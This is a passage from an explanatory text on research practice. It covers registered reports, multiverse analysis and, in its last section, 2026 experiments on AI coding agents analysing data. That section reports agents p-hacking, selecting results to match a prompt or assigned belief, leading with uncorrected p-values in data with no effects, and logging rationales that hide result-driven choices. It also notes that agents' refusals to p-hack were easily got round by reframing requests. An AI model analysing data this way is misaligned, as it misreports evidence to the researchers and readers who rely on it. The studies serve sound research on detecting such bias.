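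The sport science results show a difference in the same direction but add little evidence. Tsai and colleagues found only ten registered reports with a hypothesis, and the difference in first hypotheses could easily be due to chance. The difference across all hypotheses was statistically significant, but 41 hypotheses from ten papers are weaker evidence than 41 from separate papers, because hypotheses in the same study tend to succeed or fail together.

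### What else could explain the gap

Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, so the format may attract different studies. It may attract more replications, which often fail, but this would explain little of the gap in positive results. According to O'Mahony, when replications are left out, the share of positive results that Scheel and colleagues found in registered reports rises only to about 50%.

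A harder problem is that authors may save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports. A researcher who half expects a null result has good reason to want guaranteed publication, while one who is confident of a positive result may not want to wait for review. None of these comparisons measured how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. Researchers could measure this by asking experts to predict the outcomes without seeing the results, much as forecasters predicted the outcomes of SCORE's replications.

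Parapsychology offers a useful check. If nobody has psychic powers, every hypothesis that assumes them is false, so authors can't save the riskier ones for registered reports. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe how, decades before *Cortex* offered registered reports, Martin Johnson introduced a similar format at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. They compared 17 years of registered and ordinary papers in that journal and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the format reduced questionable practices.

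*Study preregistration* (2026) makes a similar comparison using a more recent parapsychology registry, which recorded plans but did not guarantee journal publication. Of 100 hypotheses in registered studies with posted results, 16% were supported, compared with 47% of 204 hypotheses in unregistered papers. Some of the hypotheses may have concerned ordinary psychology, which would help explain why even the registered figure is well above 5%. It is hard to attribute the whole difference to risk-taking.

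A low rate of positive results doesn't by itself show that research is good, because a badly designed study can also miss a real effect. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues therefore asked 353 researchers to review the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). About half of the ordinary papers had the same lead author as a registered report, and the other half covered a similar topic in the same journal around the same time.

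Each reviewer assessed one registered report and one matched paper, in random order. Before seeing any results, they read the introduction and methods and scored them on eight criteria, such as the importance of the question. They then scored the results and discussion on seven more. Finally, they read the title and abstract and gave four overall ratings. On average, registered reports did better on all 19 criteria. The advantage was substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. It was slight for novelty, where the margin of error included a small advantage for ordinary papers. This offers some reassurance that the format does not produce dull research.

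Comparing papers by the same lead authors is a good answer to the objection that careful researchers choose registered reports, but those researchers may still choose the format for their best-designed projects. The blinding was also only partial, so some reviewers may have recognised registered reports and judged them more favourably for it. Finally, the reviewers gave opinions about quality, which may not match how well the findings would replicate.

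The Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports and whose research director co-led the study, said that a randomized trial would give firmer evidence about cause. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek and colleagues, 2022) set out a plan for one, but no results seem to have appeared. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (SIPS, 2026), a summary of a review presented to a society for improving psychology, still describes the evidence as limited and adds that the benefits may depend on how well journals run the process.

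A reviewer's approval doesn't guarantee that a registered report avoids the loose plans that weaken preregistration. O'Mahony expected reviewers to insist on clear hypotheses, but on average 69% of the hypotheses in a registered report were clearly identifiable, against 68% in an ordinary article. She suggests that HARKing may make the ordinary articles look better, since it's easy to state a clear prediction when you already know the answer. But she also cites later work by Scheel, who found many hypotheses in registered reports so vague that it was impossible to tell how the authors had tested them.

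### Delay, large samples and existing data

The first stage typically adds several months before the research can start, which is a serious obstacle for someone on a short contract or a grant with a spending deadline. Clinical researchers may also have to satisfy an ethics committee. If the journal's reviewers then ask for a design change, the researchers have to go back to the committee, which may refuse the change.

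Journals also tend to require high power. Binney and colleagues report that *Cortex* requires 90% power at a significance threshold of 0.02. The memory course study would then need about 80 pairs of pupils instead of 20, assuming that pupils who took the course would win 70% of pairs in the long run. Journals often encourage authors to plan for the smallest effect that would matter, because published estimates tend to be exaggerated. If she planned for pupils who took the course to win 60% of pairs, she would need more than 300 pairs.

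Large samples make null results more informative, but some researchers can't get them. Binney and colleagues found that only one of the 62 registered reports that *Cortex* accepted from 2018 to 2022 involved people with a neuropsychological condition. Nearly half of the ordinary articles that the journal accepted in 2022 did. An ethics committee may even reject a bigger study because of the burden on patients.

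In return, authors have a good chance of acceptance. Houck, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *Registered reports in forensic science*, cite figures from *PLOS Biology*, which accepted 88% of registered reports and 50% of ordinary submissions. They think the difference may arise because reviewers can help to fix a study before it is run.

The format suits studies that test a hypothesis. It has little to offer a researcher who wants to explore a dataset without a prediction, or whose next experiment depends on what happened in the last one a few days ago. It also fits awkwardly with existing data, because reviewers usually can't verify that an author hasn't looked. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a platform that reviews plans independently of journals, handles this by grading the risk on a scale of six levels:

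- At level 6, none of the data exist yet.
- At level 5, the data exist but the authors can't get at them, for instance because an agency holds them.
- At levels 4 and 3, the authors could have looked at the data, or have even downloaded them, but certify that they haven't looked.
- At levels 2 and 1, the authors have seen some of the data and must take extra precautions, such as a much stricter significance threshold.

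From level 4 down, control of p-hacking depends partly on the authors' word. Protection against publication bias remains at every level, because reviewers still decide without knowing the results.

### Uptake and abandoned plans

By June 2021, the Center for Open Science counted 295 journals that had adopted registered reports, mostly in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences. Around that time, only 94 journals had published any, for a total of 591 completed reports, a tiny number compared with the ordinary literature. Even at *Cortex*, they made up only about a tenth of the research articles accepted from 2018 to 2022. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues consider the evidence for registered reports much clearer than that for preregistration alone, but describe the uptake of both in their field as very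 low. So registered reports are now limited more by how few researchers submit them than by how few journals accept them.

Acceptance doesn't guarantee that the study will happen as planned, or at all. The cancer biology replications described earlier were registered reports, and *eLife* published the accepted plans for repeating 87 experiments from 29 papers. Errington and colleagues completed 50 of the experiments, and for 6 of the papers they completed none. Laboratory work often goes wrong in ways that reviewers can't foresee from a plan, such as when cells don't grow.

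The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* reports a broader check by a team led by the psychologist Peter Clayson. Of 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers fully followed the plan. The figures combine the two formats, so they can't show whether a second review keeps authors closer to their plans. Some of the studies without published papers may still be in progress.

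In-principle acceptance commits the journal to publishing, but the researcher can still withdraw the paper if the result is disappointing, and the study then goes unpublished. Because the plans at *eLife* are public, readers can see which experiments are missing. In 2018, only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted the format required authors to make the accepted plan public. By 2021, 87% of the 213 with published policies either required this or published the plan themselves. At the remaining journals, there may be no public record of a withdrawn study.

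## Multiverse analysis: running all the defensible analyses

Preregistration and registered reports commit a researcher to one analysis, but another might have been just as defensible and given a different answer. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible specifications, or a large sample of them, and reports the spread of results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed and named the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They point out that a choice made before seeing the data can still be arbitrary, and that readers of a preregistered study don't learn what the alternatives would have shown.

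### Sixty analyses of the memory course

Suppose a researcher tests the memory course on a few hundred pupils. She starts by listing the choices that her question leaves open, with the reasonable options for each:

- Outcome (3 options): words recalled after an hour, words recalled the next day, or names matched to faces.
- Exclusions (4 options): keep everyone, drop pupils who missed a session, drop scores more than 3 standard deviations from the average, or drop scores more than 2.5 away.
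- Control variables (5 options): none, age, earlier school marks, age and marks, or age, marks and parents' education.

She then crosses the lists, combining every option with every other, which gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 specifications. If some combinations made no sense, she would remove them. She runs the same comparison in all 60 and reports every result. Because 60 results are hard to take in, she also groups them by choice. She might find this:

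| Outcome | Specifications | Significant | Typical gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled the next day | 20 | 18 | 0.30 |
| Words recalled after an hour | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Names matched to faces | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

A paper that reported only one of the 18 significant results for next-day recall would be accurate, but readers would think the evidence is stronger than it is. The full set of analyses shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of memory test and hardly at all on exclusions or control variables. The course may help only with lasting recall, or the next-day result may be luck, and she can test these explanations next.

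### The ovulation studies

Steegen and colleagues demonstrated the method on the two studies in which Durante and colleagues linked ovulation to women's politics and religion. They listed five definitions of the fertile days, all from papers by Durante and her collaborators, and three ways of deciding who counted as single. They also varied how to predict a woman's next period and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. After they removed inconsistent combinations, 120 specifications remained for the first study and 210 for the second. With each specification, they tested whether fertility affected single women differently from women in relationships.

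| Outcome | Published p-value | Specifications that were significant |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 42% |
| Economic attitudes | Not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Choice of candidate for a donation | 0.002 | 57% |

In the first study, only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a significant result for religiosity, and Steegen and colleagues judged the finding too fragile to take seriously. For outcomes where close to 50% of specifications were significant, they thought readers should reserve judgement unless someone could give good reasons for preferring some options to others.

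The result for social attitudes depended mainly on the classification of women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". Nearly every specification was significant when Steegen and colleagues counted these women as single, as the original researchers had, but none was when they counted them as in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed this choice and cut the two sets to 40 and 70 specifications. Steegen and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse and recommend doing it through better measurement and more precise theory.

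### The specification curve and its joint test

It is hard to say how many significant specifications are enough. If the memory course is useless, an average of 3 in 60 will be significant by chance, but the 60 analyses share most of their data, so their results tend to agree. If all 60 always agreed, the researcher would find no significant results in 95% of studies and 60 in the other 5%.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, offer a graph and a test that deal with this. The graph, called the specification curve, lines up the estimates from smallest to largest and marks beneath each one the options that produced it. A reader can quickly see whether, for example, all the large estimates come from the same outlier rule.

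The test estimates how often a set of specifications would produce results this strong if there were no effect. For the memory course, the researcher would shuffle the labels that record who took it, which breaks any link between the course and the scores but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. She would run all 60 specifications on the shuffled data, count the significant results, and repeat the process 500 times. If 10 of the 500 shuffled datasets produced at least 21 significant results, the number she found in the real data, the joint p-value would be 10/500, or 0.02. For studies without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues use a related resampling method.

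In *Specification Curve* (2015), an earlier draft, they applied the test to a claim by Jung and colleagues that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters in the same journal, arguing for different analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues varied five choices, including which extreme storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, and got 1,728 specifications. Of these, 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction, but this is weak evidence because analyses that share their data usually agree on the direction even when there is no effect. Only 37 were significant, and 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets produced at least that many significant results.

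They also examined two findings from an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers fictitious CVs.

| Finding | Specifications | Significant, in the predicted direction | Joint p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier | 1,728 | 37 | 0.85 |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer calls from employers | 90 | 85 | Below 0.002 |
| A better CV helps those applicants less | 90 | 13 | 0.16 |

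The joint test is more reliable than individual regressions when the statistical model is wrong. In a simulation with an unsuitable model, Simonsohn and colleagues found false positives in over 40% of individual regressions, while the joint test's false positive rate stayed close to 5%. The test still requires judgement. The p-values in the table come from counting significant results, but a researcher could use the median estimate instead, which gives p = 0.03 for the third finding. Shuffling also assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, which is doubtful for the years before 1979, when the official lists did not mix male and female names.

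### Many analysts, one question

A researcher can give the same data to many analysts and see what they choose, rather than listing the options herself. In an experiment published in 2022, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as welfare. The teams all used the same international survey data. They first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then designed their own analyses. No two teams made the same major decisions or got the same set of numerical results.

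Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined whether the results followed the analysts' views. They covered 71 of the teams, 158 researchers and 1,253 statistical models. The estimates clustered around zero but ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Before the analysis began, the organisers asked every researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In teams that favoured tougher laws, 11.9% of models showed that immigration significantly reduced support for social programmes, compared with 2.8% in teams that favoured relaxed ones.

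After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau found a gap between the two camps' estimates equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Five design choices accounted for about two thirds of this gap. One was whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving. Other participants, who reviewed the designs without knowing the results, rated teams in both camps lower than moderate teams.

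The 2022 paper concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results, but its analysis held the teams' design choices constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect of ideology, because ideology affects the results through those choices.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published figures but traced the result to what they call a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had compared teams within categories of academic discipline, and four teams were each alone in their category. Their 80 estimates, which went against the hypothesis, therefore had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected this, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau rejected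 the criticism and said they had already acknowledged the limits of their small sample.

Both sides ran a multiverse analysis. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 models and found an effect of ideology, at the looser 10% threshold, in 88.2% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 and, according to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), found a significant effect in only three, the original model and two close variants. Only nine teams favoured tougher laws, and the average estimates of the two camps hardly differed before the adjustment for discipline. The evidence that results followed the analysts' politics is therefore weak, although it is undisputed that the estimates varied widely.

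#### SCORE's test of 100 claims

One question about immigration can't show how often analysts disagree in general. For SCORE's robustness study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They chose one claim from each and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge* (2026), 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. Each analyst received the data and the research question and decided how to do the analysis.

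| Compared with the original study | Share of reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 34% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 57% |
| Same conclusion | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, 0.05 standard deviations is less than one point and 0.20 is three points. The 0.05 standard is strict, and missing it may not matter much. But 43% of reanalyses also missed the 0.20 standard. That is a substantial disagreement, since the typical original effect in SCORE's replication study was only about half a standard deviation.

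In about a third of the studies, all the analysts reached the original conclusion. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree in only 22% of studies, so some claims were more robust than others. Experiments were more robust than observational studies, in which researchers have more decisions to make about how to compare groups. Experienced analysts were as likely to diverge as others, so inexperience doesn't explain the disagreement.

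Agreement among analysts doesn't show that a claim is true, because they all use the same data. If the pupils who took the memory course happened to do well on the day of the test, most reasonable analyses will favour the course. This helps explain how 74% of SCORE's reanalyses could support the original conclusion when only about half of its papers replicated, though the reanalyses and replications covered different samples of papers.

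### Which analyses belong in the set

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that a multiverse often mixes good analyses with bad ones and treats them all alike. They describe three ways in which specifications can fail to be equivalent:

- Some measure the same thing less well. An analyst who replaces a 25-item questionnaire with one of its questions gets a much noisier measure, which makes real effects look smaller.
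- Some answer a different question. Adding a control variable can change what the estimate means.
- Some have less power or precision. In one study they cite, the choice of exclusion rule changed the sample from 300 people to 114.

A few bad options can affect most of the specifications in a multiverse. Five yes-or-no choices produce 32 specifications, and if one option is clearly better for each choice, only one specification gets all five right. With three options per choice, only one in 243 does. The median across the whole set then provides little information about the effect.

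Del Giudice and Gangestad illustrated this with invented data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation with 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. Across the 1,216 specifications, the median effect was 0.01. Only 27% of the effects were significant, and some of those were in the wrong direction. A reader would probably have concluded that inflammation had no effect.

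The main problem was that half the specifications controlled for fatigue. In the invented data, both inflammation and depression made people tired. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation must have some other reason to be tired, and often it is depression. Controlling for fatigue therefore makes inflammation look protective. When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the six specifications that suited the question, all were significant, with estimates between 0.14 and 0.16. (These fell short of 0.20 partly because the blood markers measured inflammation imperfectly.)

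They knew which six to keep because they had written the simulation. If inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression, a researcher who wants the direct effect should control for fatigue. Six specifications that followed this assumption gave a median of −0.02. The data fitted both accounts equally well, so deciding between them would take an experiment or a better theory rather than more analyses. In such cases, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running a separate multiverse for each account instead of averaging across them.

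#### Choosing the list to suit the answer

If researchers decide which specifications are good enough, they can also pick the ones that suit them. The researcher with the memory course could declare next-day recall the only proper measure and report that 18 of 20 specifications were significant. A critic could add reading and arithmetic scores to the original set. If none of the 40 new specifications was significant, the critic could report that 21 of 100 were significant.

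Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that without preregistration, researchers may decide whether analyses are equivalent based on whether they support the desired result. Even honest researchers can choose different sets of analyses. Orben and Przybylski used specification curves and concluded that any association between teenagers' digital technology use and their well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices, ran another curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. Del Giudice and Gangestad had also criticised Orben and Przybylski's set because it included more than 15,000 shortened measures of well-being, many of them very unreliable.

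Defenders of the method accept that choosing which analyses to include takes judgement. Steegen and colleagues argue that reporting a single analysis is more misleading, because it hides that judgement. Simonsohn and colleagues never proposed including analyses that a researcher considers invalid. They argue that it is harder to select a whole family of analyses without anyone noticing than to select one, and that researchers can preregister the family. Del Giudice and Gangestad want researchers to use evidence or theory to justify every option they include or leave out, so that others can challenge the reasons.

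These are good reasons to prefer a multiverse to a single unexplained analysis, but they don't make the headline percentage trustworthy. In the dispute over ideology, the same data gave 88% with one list of specifications and under 4% with another. The percentage also isn't a probability, so if 35% of the specifications for the memory course are significant, that doesn't mean the course has a 35% chance of working. Rohrer and colleagues, who include one of the method's inventors, still find multiverse analysis valuable for criticising studies and thinking through choices, but urge researchers not to take it too seriously as a way of settling questions.

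### Fragile results and selective researchers

A fragile result is not evidence that anybody went looking for it. Durante and colleagues' first finding on religiosity was one of only 7 significant results among 120 specifications. Someone who tried all 120 and reported the best would have ended up with one of those seven, but so could someone who fixed every choice in advance and got lucky. Steegen and colleagues say their method is not a formal test for questionable practices. It uses no record of which analyses the researchers ran, so it can't reveal which ones they ran or why. Alice, who doesn't know that selective reporting misleads, and Carol, who does, would have identical multiverses if they had the same data.

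A robust result can also be selectively reported. If a critic varies the exclusions and control variables in the paper that reported reading but left out memory, reading may improve in every specification. Those results would not reveal the missing memory test.

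## Selective analysis by AI agents

Human researchers rarely record the analyses they discard. An AI agent, a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by running code and using other tools, can leave a log of everything it tried. Experimenters can also give an agent the same data many times, change one sentence of the instructions, and compare the results, which they can't do with a human researcher.

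Agents already do a good deal of real analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 which found that 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. The experiments described here used two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running various language models.

An agent given data could p-hack, follow forking paths, or report the same analysis whatever the results look like. Four experiments from 2026 reached different conclusions, partly because they put different kinds of pressure on the agents.

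### Asking for a significant result

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) reports on 640 sessions run under eight prompts. According to the summary in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), standard prompts and prompts that hinted at a direction moved the estimates only modestly, but more explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate them. The agents' refusals to p-hack were also easy to get round, because a request that presented the practice as legitimate could succeed where a blunt one failed.

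The same weakness has turned up in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a product). One user told it that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked it to look for valid reasons to do so. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as dropping the readings from unfavourable days. The paper doesn't give the number of sessions, so it is unclear how common this was. The company now audits completed sessions for searches across outcomes or time windows, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended after someone has seen the results.

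### Telling an agent to find support

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using immigration data that 73 human teams had analysed. Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

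| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found support, neutral prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Runs that found support, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Runs that found support, told to select | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Significantly negative estimates, neutral prompt | 19% | 23% |
| Significantly negative estimates, told to select | 26% | 25% |

The stated belief made little difference to either agent. The instruction to select greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates, so Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the bias to interpretation rather than estimation. A reader who saw only the regressions would miss most of the instruction's effect.

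The behaviour is not very different from familiar questionable practices. Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run even under the neutral prompt, and some were bound to favour the hypothesis. An agent with that many results can follow an instruction to select among them without running new analyses, just as a researcher who measured ten outcomes can report only one. This selection won't show in the distribution of all the estimates. Claude Code also changed its methods. For example, the share of its models that used ordinary regression fell from 60% to 22%, though this had little effect on the overall spread of estimates.

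Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, for instance that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. Under the instruction to select, 8 did, but that drop is too small to explain the rise in supportive verdicts from 2 to 18. Even if all 12 runs without a rule found support, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have found it too, whereas none of the 11 did under the neutral prompt. Claude Code also quoted a rule from its plan in only 2 conclusions, down from 10, which suggests that writing a rule down gave little protection when nothing made the agent apply it.

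The result for Claude Code is large, but it comes from one dataset and one wording. The agents could also search the web, so they might have found earlier analyses of the same question. Alizadeh and colleagues caution against reading the result as deliberate deception, since the agent may simply have been following instructions.

### Giving agents opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, then told it to analyse the data rigorously and use its best statistical judgement. They never asked for a particular result. The main experiment used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and covered the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each of these four questions, they gave twenty agents one belief and another twenty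 the opposing belief. Every agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds of ten, saw the results as it went, and chose one model for its final report.

On all four questions, the agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the two camps' average estimates differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for human teams, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. When the experimenters shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained between the agents' estimates.

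The 72% figure calls for caution because Miao and colleagues call the human gap ideological, but according to their methods section, they classified the 42 teams by how strongly each team believed the hypothesis. Borjas and Breznau had instead used researchers' views on immigration law. A team can expect immigration to weaken the welfare state without wanting less immigration, so the human gap may have more to do with expectations than with politics.

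The logs show that the two camps got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them widened as the agents decided what to try next, and widened again when each chose its final model. In one case, two agents had found almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare, and they responded in different ways that would each look sensible in a paper. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated the association as a consistent finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and planned models that would adjust for them.

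Across the immigration runs, pro-immigration agents were about twice as likely as anti-immigration agents to measure immigration by the number of people arriving, which tended to give positive estimates. They were less likely to use the number of immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. But the choice of measure can't fully explain the gap, which remained when every agent had to use the same measure of immigration and the same outcome. A preregistration that fixed only those two choices would still have left plenty of room for selective analysis.

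#### What reviewers could see

Another AI system, Codex with GPT-5.4, reviewed the 160 final reports for major errors and passed 137 (86%). Neither camp's reports did significantly worse in this review. Miao and colleagues also asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields to assess 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

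Another agent had already checked the analyses and repaired some of the statistics, so these figures don't mean that 86% of the agents' raw work was sound. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, and the average reviewer passed 69%. More importantly, they saw only a summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as in a typical paper, and not the 99 models that the agent had left out. They therefore couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen a defensible analysis because its result was the most convenient.

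### Data with no effects in them

These experiments on real data cannot show how often an agent's finding is false, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore invented a randomised trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers made 100 such datasets and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" that could motivate a team's next study.

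| Model | Datasets with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

An agent that fixed one analysis in advance would have scored about 5%. An agent that tested all 18 outcomes and reported the best would have scored at most about 60%, by the formula for independent tests. Opus could have reached its score that way, but the other three must also have varied something else, such as the sample or the control variables.

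The tests themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's chosen analyses on fresh datasets without effects, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about the share expected by chance. They also made datasets from three published experiments by either shuffling the real treatment or inventing one that never took place, and Luna found significance in 97% of these.

The prompt encouraged exploration and asked the agents to discuss how exploratory their finding was, which many did, so it would be unfair to treat every one of these findings as the result of a concealed search. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in the report, typically for more than 300 tests, while Luna corrected 58%. But no agent returned the corrected p-value as its finding, and the corrected figure appeared in the opening of only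 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings, depending on the model. Someone who read only the first paragraph would often have no reason to discount the finding, though a careful reader might.

### P-hackers, wanderers or neither

Most of this is p-hacking in form, since the agents ran many analyses and reported one that stood out. Forking paths in the strict sense, where an agent runs only one analysis, are unlikely when each extra model costs less than two cents, as it did for Miao and colleagues. However, the agents' explanations often resemble those of the honest researchers Gelman and Loken described.

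Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the immigration data and, writing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, asked it to lead with the most compelling finding. Luna decided at the start to look at six outcomes. After the first regression, it logged that running the rest was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate", which a pro-immigration think tank would be unlikely to want. Repeated runs on parts of the data showed that its choice did depend on the results.

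A log is good evidence of what an agent ran but much weaker evidence of why. The explanations are text the model generated as it worked, and OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning. When a report corrects for 300 tests and still leads with the uncorrected p-value, ignorance of the problem in Alice's sense is a poor explanation, but that doesn't show that the agent intended to mislead.

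Gunsilius and colleagues also asked agents for the "most statistically compelling finding" in data that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger had collected from 410 fast-food restaurants to study how a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage affected employment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value, writing that it came from about 30 looks at the data and would overstate the evidence. It was also no more likely to choose an analysis when the result was favourable. It sometimes recognised the famous dataset, but it behaved much the same when the experimenters disguised the names, scales and dates. However, the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the datasets without effects.

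#### Findings that expire

The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether a stated belief affects an agent's analysis. Miao and colleagues found that it changed the results of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while Alizadeh and colleagues found almost no effect on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Only Miao and colleagues made each agent fit exactly 100 models and pick one, and that difference alone might explain the conflict.

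Gunsilius and colleagues separated the two explanations by rerunning the immigration experiment of Miao and colleagues with the original prompts and corrected data. With the older model, Sonnet 4.6, they got nearly the same result as before. Of the 18 agents with anti-immigration beliefs, 13 found a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 with pro-immigration beliefs found a significant positive one. With two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief.

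Newer models can still analyze data selectively. Luna's assigned beliefs did not influence its analysis, but it still found a significant result in 97 of 99 usable datasets that contained no effects. A model that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another, and a test of one model may not hold for its successor. Gunsilius and colleagues cite work by Queen and Zou, who found that most published findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months. A remedy that relies on knowing how a particular model behaves could go out of date just as fast.

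### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose judging a reported result against the other analyses that someone could have run on the same data. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines new data. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, holds the data fixed and imagines new analyses. It is the probability that an analysis without major errors would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In symbols, if t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the set,

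m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

The factor of 2 is there because a result can be extreme in either direction. Suppose a paper on the memory course reports a gain of 0.40 standard deviations, and only 2 of the 60 specifications, including the paper's own, give a gain at least that large. Then m = 2 × 2/60, or about 0.07. If the paper had reported a gain that 15 of the 60 specifications matched or exceeded, m would be 0.50, and the result would look ordinary.

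Listing the analyses by hand is slow, so Miao and colleagues have AI agents do it in a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. They run agents with opposing and neutral beliefs, log every model the agents fit, discard those that fail an AI review, and treat the rest as the set of analyses. For immigration, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, and the middle 95% of results ranged from negative and strongly significant to positive and significant.

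Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 results from the human teams. If the human results had been random draws from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the significant results. They see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. It might equally mean that people and agents analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model the agents never tried, and the human results had not gone through the review that removed the agents' worst work.

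The m-value depends on which analyses are in the set, which is also the main weakness of multiverse analysis. If a critic adds 40 analyses of reading and arithmetic to the set for the memory course, and all of them show smaller gains, the m-value of the same result falls from 0.07 to 0.04. Adding agents with more extreme beliefs could have a similar effect, although rebuilding the immigration set with GPT-5.4 left the ranking of the human results nearly unchanged, which is reassuring. A high m-value also doesn't make a finding true, and neither does agreement among human analysts.

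The m-value also can't show whether anyone selected the result. Luna's finding for the think tank had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though the agent's choice of analysis depended on the results. Detecting that dependence requires seeing what the agent would have done with other data.

### Replaying the agent

Resetting an AI agent and rerunning it on different data shows roughly what it would have done with those data, which nobody can find out about a human researcher. Gunsilius and colleagues use these reruns to correct the p-value.

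The correction multiplies the reported p-value by a selection multiplier, λ:

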